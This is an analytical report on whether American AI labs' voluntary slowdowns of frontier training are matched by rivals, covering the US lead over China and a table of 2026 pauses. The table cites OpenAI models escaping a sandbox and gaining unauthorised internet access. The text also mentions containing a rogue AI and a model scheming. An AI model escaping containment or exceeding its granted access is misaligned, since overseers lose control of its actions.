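The delay estimates allow a rough check of the objection. If Chinese developers ignored the slowdown and kept their pace, a 14-day wait by all the American companies would shorten the American lead by two to four weeks on Lifland's estimate, or at most about a third of a three-month lead. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait would take 3.5 to 5 months off the lead by the later milestone. That would use up all or nearly all of a four-month lead but leave at least three months of an eight-month one, and the AI Futures Project puts the American lead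 somewhere between those figures. The objection is therefore weak against what Anthropic has done so far but stronger against the law it wants. It is weaker if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, because a pause on new releases would also give them less to distil.

Lifland accepts that the lead is limited, but disagrees with the critics who conclude that America should race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the Americans were serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much a year or two of slowdown would reduce the risk. If Amodei is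 right, coordination among democracies might be nearly enough.

Beijing rejected the September essay. A plan that asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips was always likely to meet suspicion there. The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote. The hotline could help contain a rogue AI that spread from one country to the other, but it does not slow anyone's training.

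### Whether rivals have matched the restraint

Amodei's hope that rivals will follow rests on what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

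Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite practices they don't much care about, which would give other companies a false impression. He also thinks the standard Anthropic is racing towards is still far too low to justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. Amodei himself says that a company in second place can still raise standards, but less powerfully.

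The record so far includes few changes in training or release, as opposed to statements of support.

| When in 2026 | Company | Change in training or release | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run on hold | Escape from a sandbox and the Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI | Suspended training of its most capable models and abandoned one run | Unauthorised internet access by a model |
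| October | OpenAI | No internet access for frontier models in training | A series of incidents |
| By 30 November | Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | Classifiers that need improvement |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed pretraining to January | Precaution |

OpenAI has shown restraint, but mostly in response to its own accidents. The August pause came before Amodei's essay, so it cannot have been a response to that essay. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI in one respect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) notes that a footnote in the November essay credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and use since the summer. The clearest case of one company matching another is still Altman's promise on evaluators, which adds scrutiny without causing delay.

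OpenAI answered the November essay within hours. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, along with shared safety standards. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Reece observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how far it gets ahead of people. Neither of OpenAI's two principles sets a waiting period like Anthropic's.

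A limit on capability needs a common measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If companies published this figure for models still in development, they would find it harder to race in secret. But perplexity would be a poor guide to whether a model is scheming, because a model can predict text well whatever its aims.

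The day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, according to Constantin. This does not suggest that Google was joining its rivals in slowing down, but it also does not prove that Google sped up because they slowed down.

The trailing companies kept releasing models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon released Ergo the day after Amodei's second essay. DeepSeek published its risk policy two days after that, but the policy restricts the release of weights, not training. Nothing suggests that these companies sped up or slowed down their training plans because of the American commitments.

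The slowdown is not visible in public models, which have improved at least as fast since the leaders began to call for restraint as they did before. On Raschka's index, the best closed models gained more than twice as many points between early September and 3 December as they had over the summer. Companies had probably done much of the work behind these models before September.

Many readers doubted that it had. 凤凰网 quotes one who hoped Google would crush both companies, and another who accused them of exploiting public fear to win federal protection from competitors before they had to face Google, open-weight models and China. The accusation is hard to dismiss for the proposed laws, since rules that bind everyone can favour the companies that helped write them. It is a weaker explanation of why a company would abandon a training run or give up six weeks with no guarantee that its rivals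 would do the same.

As of early December, OpenAI has partly matched Anthropic's restraint, while Google and the open-weight developers have mostly ignored it. There is no good evidence that any rival has exploited that restraint, but a rival would need months to use Anthropic's delay to build a better model, and the delay began only in November. It is also too early to say whether rivals slow down when one company does, as they do in Gan's model.
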